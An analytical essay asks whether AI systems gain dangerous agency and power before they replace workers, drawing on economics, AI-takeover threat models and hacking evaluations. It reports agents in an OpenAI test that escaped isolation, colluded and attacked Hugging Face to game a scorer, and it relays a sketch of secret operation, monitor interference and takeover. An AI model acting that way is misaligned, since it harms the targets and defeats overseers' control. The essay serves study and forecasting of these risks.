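Suppose a bakery sells $1,000 worth of bread a day and has to close if its bakers strike. The owner loses $1,000 in sales each day of a strike, so the bakers can insist on a good share of the money and perhaps a say in how the bakery runs. Once machines can do most of the baking, a strike costs the owner only $100 a day, and the bakers can insist on much less. A tool that complements a worker has the opposite effect. The microscope strengthens the grain laboratory technician's position because it made her harder to do without.

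Brynjolfsson also argues that power has stayed spread among many people because useful knowledge has. No one person can know everything it takes to run even a medium-sized business, and an employer can't own what is in an employee's head. When the knowledge moves into a machine, somebody can own it, sell it or gather it all in one place.

A fully automated economy could still share its wealth through taxes and payments to everyone. But people who contributed nothing to production would be in a weak position if those in charge later decided to pay them less. Brynjolfsson thinks societies may drift into the "Turing Trap", where people without power have no way to improve their situation, because too many people have reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like the challenge of imitating human abilities, managers find it easier to cut labour costs than to invent new products, and the American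 tax code taxes labour more heavily than equipment.

He doesn't regard the trap as inevitable. For most of the past two centuries, technologies that made workers more productive mattered more than those that replaced them, and median hourly pay has risen more than tenfold since 1820. People also have sources of bargaining power other than work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians try hard to win their votes. This is a good reason to doubt that people who lose their jobs will automatically lose their political influence. It is less reassuring if nearly everyone loses their job at once, since pensioners can count on sympathetic relatives who still work and pay taxes.

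*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI's abilities could be so comprehensive that displaced workers would never find new roles. The owners could then turn their economic power into political power, and use that to become richer still. Job replacement is enough to weaken a particular group, such as the bakers, but people in general would lose their bargaining power only if machines came close to general replacement.

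Neither version requires agency, since an owner can gain power from machines that only follow a fixed sequence. But agents might give their owners additional kinds of power. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having access to an agent, having a good one and having many. These advantages can multiply each other. A property developer with 10,000 capable agents could flood a public consultation with individually argued responses, while a resident with one basic agent could send a single letter. Studies that the paper cites found that more capable agents could consistently negotiate better deals against weaker ones.

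The same technology could spread power instead. Cheap agents could compare prices, spot tricks in contracts and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them. Whether owners gain depends partly on competition, as with the legal program, and partly on how large firms become. Hadfield and Koh suggest that firms stop growing partly because people are slow to share what they know and don't always work hard for their employer. AI agents may have neither limitation. In one model they describe, as coordination costs fall, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few giant firms that operate across many industries. They add that large firms don't necessarily have the power to raise prices, so the effect on everyone else is unclear.

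### When institutions stop needing people

Owners could lose control as well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, even without hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company needs them to work. People who are unhappy enough can refuse. As machines take over these roles, refusal does less damage, so an institution can ignore people's wishes with little consequence. An institution that keeps people in charge for their own sake may also lose out to competitors that don't. A company owner who insists on making every decision herself would be in the same position as the trader who wanted to approve every transaction.

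Each step could be small and sensible on its own. Suppose that every year a city hands machines a tenth of the decisions people still make, because the machines make them faster and better. After 20 years, people make only 12% of the decisions. By then the machines may also write most of what citizens read about the city, and few officials may remember how to do the work.

This argument requires much less agency than Karnofsky's. The machines need to make decisions without asking, but they don't need to want power or plan very far ahead. In the full version, they would have to replace people in nearly all work, including as officials and soldiers. An early version might require less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. If such teams are more efficient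 but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while a person is still formally in charge.

People can depend on machines without losing control of them, as they depend on lifts to live in tall buildings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. It therefore separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. People in the city might have little influence now but be unlikely to lose it for good if voters could still return decisions to people at the next election.

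Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people would notice what was happening, debate it, organise and fight back, as they have with other technologies. He compares a new technology to an open door that people must still decide to walk through.

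A small model shows how much this objection matters. Suppose machines take over 10% of people's remaining decisions each year, and people take back 5% of the machines' decisions. The two flows balance when

people's share = 5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 33%

Without any resistance, people's share would fall towards zero. So even fairly weak resistance can change where the process ends.

But people need influence to resist. Suppose people would take back 5% of the machines' decisions if they were fully in charge, and that this rate falls in proportion to their own share of decisions. Their share then still falls towards zero. If the rate starts at 20% instead, they keep half of the decisions. In this version, resistance works only if it is strong while people still have plenty of influence.

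Jedlička expects much of the conflict to start early, because people will respond to what they think AI is about to do as well as to what it has already done. That supports his objection, but the future he describes is still not peaceful, since he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions and not only from AI.

### Cheap thinking and new agents

The arguments so far involve two changes, which Grace distinguished in an April 2026 essay, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*. The first is a large supply of cheap *cognitive labour*, or useful thinking. The second is the arrival of many new agents, which she calls "guys", each with its own goals.

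Until recently, nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, so it was expensive and, because everyone is born with one brain, fairly evenly spread. People sell much of their thinking to employers but keep some to work out what they want, negotiate and follow politics. Machines could make thinking far more plentiful but also far more concentrated. An ordinary voter already struggles to see through professional political spin, and would struggle more against an opponent able to devote a million times as much thinking to it.

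The arrival of new agents would be a separate change, because a tool can think usefully without having an agenda or acting independently. But companies are working hard to turn AI into agents. The human population can't grow very quickly, whereas anyone with enough computers could create new AI agents almost at once. Nobody understands very well how these agents' minds work, or knows what they value or what they would do if people couldn't stop them.

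Grace thinks either change alone would be a big deal but probably not an extinction risk. Plentiful thinking seems "actively great" to her, and a less equal distribution of it seems bad but not fatal. The danger comes from both changes together, because agents that don't care whether humanity flourishes could then control most of the new thinking.

This is consistent with her 2022 argument that the proceeds of AI's work would go to its owners, because an agent controls its own thinking while it works, whoever gets the proceeds. Suppose eight billion people each keep a quarter of their thinking for their own purposes, which makes two billion brains' worth. If machines do 100 billion brains' worth of thinking and use 2% of it for their own aims, they think as much about those aims as all people do about theirs, and the owners might still be entirely satisfied with the other 98%.

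In the essay, Grace asserts, without explaining why, that a small group of people with nearly all the world's thinking power would be less deadly than machines with it, and that the machines' aims would diverge far from what their developers intended. Her argument also requires both general or near-general replacement and a high degree of agency.

In 2014, she wrote that she saw no reason why a machine worth as much as a human should have agency. She now thinks companies are likely to build agents because they are much more valuable than a bundle of tools that a person has to operate. These views are compatible because a microscope can still be worth a salary, even if a company that wants to sell as much thinking as possible has a reason to sell it as agents.

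### Whether a powerful machine would take everything

Even a machine with its own goals and overwhelming power might not destroy the people under its control. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) assumes a machine that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare, and asks when it would rather trade with people than rob them.

If people can punish theft severely enough, the machine trades. If they can't, but several such machines compete and people can move between them, each machine limits what it takes so that people don't leave. If one machine rules everyone and nobody can leave, it may still behave like a tax collector. Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year. A machine that seizes all of them gets 100 once, because people then stop making more than they need to survive. A machine that takes 40 a year keeps getting 40. If it values each year's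 takings at 90% of the previous year's, the whole stream is worth

40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400

so taxing people is better than robbing them. Robbing them pays only if the machine values next year's takings at less than 60% of this year's.

Thompson also considers a machine with no long-term stake in humanity. People could still refuse to produce more than they need, and the machine can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it may have to pay for them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine cares little about the future.

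These results are less comforting under general replacement, because they depend on people making something useful to the machine that it can't get more cheaply without them. If machines can do nearly all work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, a patient ruler has little reason to protect people's output and may have other uses for the land and energy they need. Farmers, for example, kept far fewer draught horses once tractors could plough for less.

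## Whether the traits can appear without replacing workers

A machine could fail at most of a person's job, or cost far more than the person, and still do one dangerous thing well. For this reason, AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically reaches that level. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats cyberattacks and mass unemployment as separate risks, the first caused by people who misuse AI and the second by AI's effects on society, so neither has to come first.

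### When one success is enough

An employer who replaces a bookkeeper needs a machine that gets the accounts right every week for less than the bookkeeper's wage. An extortionist who wants to break into a company's network only needs to get in once. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure what AI agents can do, describes a formula that helps to compare the two:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance of success

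If an attempt costs $2,000 and works one time in ten, each success costs $20,000 on average. No employer would pay that for work a person does for $500. But a criminal who expected a ransom of $1 million would pay it, and so would a laboratory looking for a discovery worth $10 million.

A failure can also hurt an employer more than an attacker. An employer can be fined for wrong accounts, and wouldn't keep a bookkeeper who got them right only 30% of the time. An attacker whose break-in fails may lose only the effort, unless the attempt alerts the victim. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten.

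### What agents cost compared with people

In a December 2025 post, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what agents cost per hour of human work. For programming tasks that an agent completes half the time, he divided the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need. The post's chart shows a human software engineer costing about $120 an hour.

| Agent | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
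|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour | $120 an hour |
| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour |

Half the attempts fail, so an hour of successful work costs about twice as much as an hour of attempted work, or $700 for o3 on its longest tasks. Ord concluded that the best agents could become like Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but are not practical. He also suspected the OpenAI prices were several times too high, because they were still estimates. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, since the value of longer tasks might rise as fast as their cost.

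Newer agents can be cheap even on difficult work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave several models long AI research tasks in June and July 2026, and the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model. American software developers earn $71.20 an hour on average, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), so a task on even the most expensive model cost about as much as an hour and a quarter of a developer's time. Waiting for an agent can add to the cost. If a run costs $2 and takes ten minutes, a person on the average American wage of $33.54 an hour who waits for it adds another $5.59.

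Agents that cost less than people may not replace them. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR then let agents spend more than $10,000 and found that people became the better buy at a budget somewhere between zero and about $3,000. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5% before they largely stopped producing useful ideas. Two others found only random noise.

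Cheaper agents would have changed these results little, because the agents' progress levelled off however much they spent. The human figure is very uncertain, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newest models. But the experiment suggests that limited ability, more than price, kept these agents from replacing researchers.

### Control before growth

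If dangerous abilities need not be cheap or broadly useful, economic growth may be a poor warning sign of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), where he objected to defining powerful AI by its effect on world output. One common definition of a gradual, or "slow", arrival of powerful AI, for instance, was that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

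Kokotajlo thought the more important date was the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might depend on different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow.

Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2030 but takes six years to spread, because companies have to design products and build factories. AI that could take control of a government arrives in 2033 and needs one year. The point of no return then comes in 2034, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI arrived first.

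An AI that is expensive to run could also have the feared traits before it replaces most workers. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $1 million a day to run and is the power behind a political faction. A government or a large company could afford that $365 million a year. But a million copies would cost $365 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces, so the AI couldn't do most people's jobs as cheaply as they do. In another of his scenarios, an AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, about 300 times the average American wage, but is clever enough to defeat its opponents.

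Kokotajlo suggests that a badly designed AI could win without defeating many people, by convincing those in charge that its safeguards work and that the people asking for more are paranoid. Some of his scenarios don't require the AI to have any agency. A company that dismissed the risks of AI might use tool AI to win the argument, or AI made for persuasion might damage public debate so badly that society could no longer deal with those risks.

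Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the same essay posted on another forum, replied with historical figures suggesting that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his argument still held. He had already warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

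Growth could also stay low for political reasons. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist without making everybody rich.

### The argument that deployment comes first

The opposing view is that a machine can't control much until people have put it to work. Power over a country takes computers, electricity, factories and people who follow orders. Managing these also takes practical experience, which a system gets by doing the work and making mistakes. On this view, a machine would need years of broad use before it could be a serious threat, and that use would show up in company accounts and employment figures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI on less important decisions first, which supports this view.

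There are also many more ways to be useful than ways to take over the world, so some useful machines would probably come first. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better software) as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. That increase would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or two if it grew a hundredfold.

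But Davidson's 20% refers to what AI *could* automate. Two years might pass before most companies had reorganised their work, so even if his estimate is right, people might get little warning from growth and employment. Kokotajlo makes a similar reply to the point about useful machines. He thinks that if growth speeds up only once AI has automated around 30% of human tasks, AI could easily have gained at least one dangerous ability by then.

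The deployment argument is strongest for lasting control. A hacker can switch off a power station without knowing how to run one, but a machine trying to keep its own electricity on would need that knowledge or the cooperation of people who had it. The argument is much weaker for harm that requires only one successful act, and the best evidence about such harm comes from hacking tests.

### Attacks on simulated networks

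The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version, and harder tests followed.

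| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would do at least this much better nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

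Both early ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders, and the models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy was harder because it had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months on it and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

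These attacks cost far less than Kokotajlo's imaginary AI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A dangerous system can cost more than a person, but GPT-6.2 Astra did not, since $168 would pay an average American software developer for less than two and a half hours. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

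An attacker can still improve the odds of success by spending more money. In other hacking tests, AISI found that each time the number of tokens a model could use doubled, its success rate rose by roughly the same amount. If a doubling added five percentage points, for example, going from 30% to 60% would take six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens. Few employers would pay for that many tokens for ordinary work, but an attacker with a valuable target might.

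The December result has limits too. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching. Some standard Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since larger budgets or human help could improve it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent attacks by people using AI on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

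No model replaced a security specialist in these tests. Companies also pay specialists to agree on what they may attack, avoid damaging working systems, explain the results and help fix the problems. A model that could only break into systems would leave much of that job undone, but it would do the part that matters to a criminal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AISI told its models to attack, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. They did so in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

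METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

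The incident closely fits the definition of agency. The agents worked for long periods without a human making decisions, and they pursued a score in a way nobody had specified. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many joined the attack though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

Most of the agents had no ordinary market value because nobody could buy them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the main model involved was an unreleased OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

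It is less clear how much this implies about power. The agents were trying to get a test score, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, thinks their behaviour was more than halfway to an AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes how future agents might complete one. They would first run secretly inside an AI company, then interfere with its monitoring and recruit newer models. They could take military power once governments and armed forces depended on systems that the agents controlled.

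Cotra's account is partly consistent with the deployment argument, because its last step requires AI to be widely used. Its first steps require only that the AI company depend on its own agents, and a national employment survey wouldn't show whether those agents were doing what the company wanted.

A commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. That distinction could matter a great deal for preventing another attack, but the agents would be just as goal-directed either way. The attack was also not an isolated case. By the time The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

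### How far job replacement had got

Mythos Preview was far from an obvious replacement for a researcher when it first completed AISI's range. METR cites a survey in Anthropic's report on the model, where only 4 of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the latest American payroll data showed no widespread loss of jobs, although young workers in exposed occupations had fallen behind. The best systems on the Remote Labor Index that year still failed more than 80% of freelance projects. The investigators of the attack gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was too much data to read themselves. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than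 human researchers".

Considerable agency and some dangerous abilities appeared well before general replacement. Whether they also appeared before job replacement is harder to establish, because employment figures show only what employers have done, and some employers may have been slow to use machines that could already do a job. The systems' poor results on whole projects are better evidence, because they measure what the systems can do.

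Some of the feared traits had not appeared. AISI's results show great skill at hacking but not broad mental superiority, and the Hugging Face agents gained unauthorised access to computers but not lasting influence over society.

### Demand without replacement

One could reply that these systems are dangerous because they are economically valuable. Companies pay for AI that writes code and works for hours on its own, and a system that does both well is likely to be good at hacking. AISI's models were general-purpose language models with their safeguards turned off, and had no special training in crime.

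The measured rates of progress fit this explanation. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similarity doesn't prove that demand for coding drove both, since larger models and better training could have improved many skills at once, but companies pay for these improvements because they expect to sell the results.

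Some buyers want the hacking ability itself. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that defenders will have to spend more on finding their own weaknesses than attackers spend on exploiting them. A security team could keep all its staff and still pay a great deal for a model that helps find those weaknesses.

This reply explains why the traits exist, but customers may want those traits in a machine that doesn't replace any workers. Suppose five million programmers each pay $1,000 a year for a coding agent that makes them faster. The developer earns $5 billion a year and can spend it on a more autonomous agent, even though no programmer has lost a job. Investors can pay for the traits even earlier, when they fund a model that has no customers yet.

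The reply therefore supports the idea that economic value and agency tend to rise together, but it gives no reason to expect that machines will replace workers *before* becoming dangerous.

### Revenue and employment as warning signs

Revenue should be an earlier warning sign than employment, because companies can sell a lot of AI before it replaces any workers. Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better guide than world output. Market value reflects what investors expect AI to do, though they can be wrong.

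But revenue doesn't always reflect how capable a model is. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no sales. A company that kept a dangerous model off the market would earn less from it, so its accounts could look most reassuring just when the model was most capable. Revenue can also grow because more people use an old model, or fall because competitors cut their prices.

A large fall in employment caused by AI would be strong evidence that machines had become very capable, but the absence of a fall would be much weaker evidence that they had not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AI has some dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 20% chance of a clear fall in employment, and if it doesn't, the chance is 5%. Seeing a fall would then raise the probability that AI has the ability from 50% to 80%, while seeing no fall would lower it only to about 46%. The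 same pattern holds for any warning sign that usually comes late.

Direct tests of dangerous abilities and records of incidents avoid this delay, but a test can become too easy within months, and a company may not notice or report an incident. There may also be little time to act on a warning. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. Its later tests found a narrower gap, but those tests came before Mythos Preview brought a jump in ability. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it, whatever the employment figures show later.
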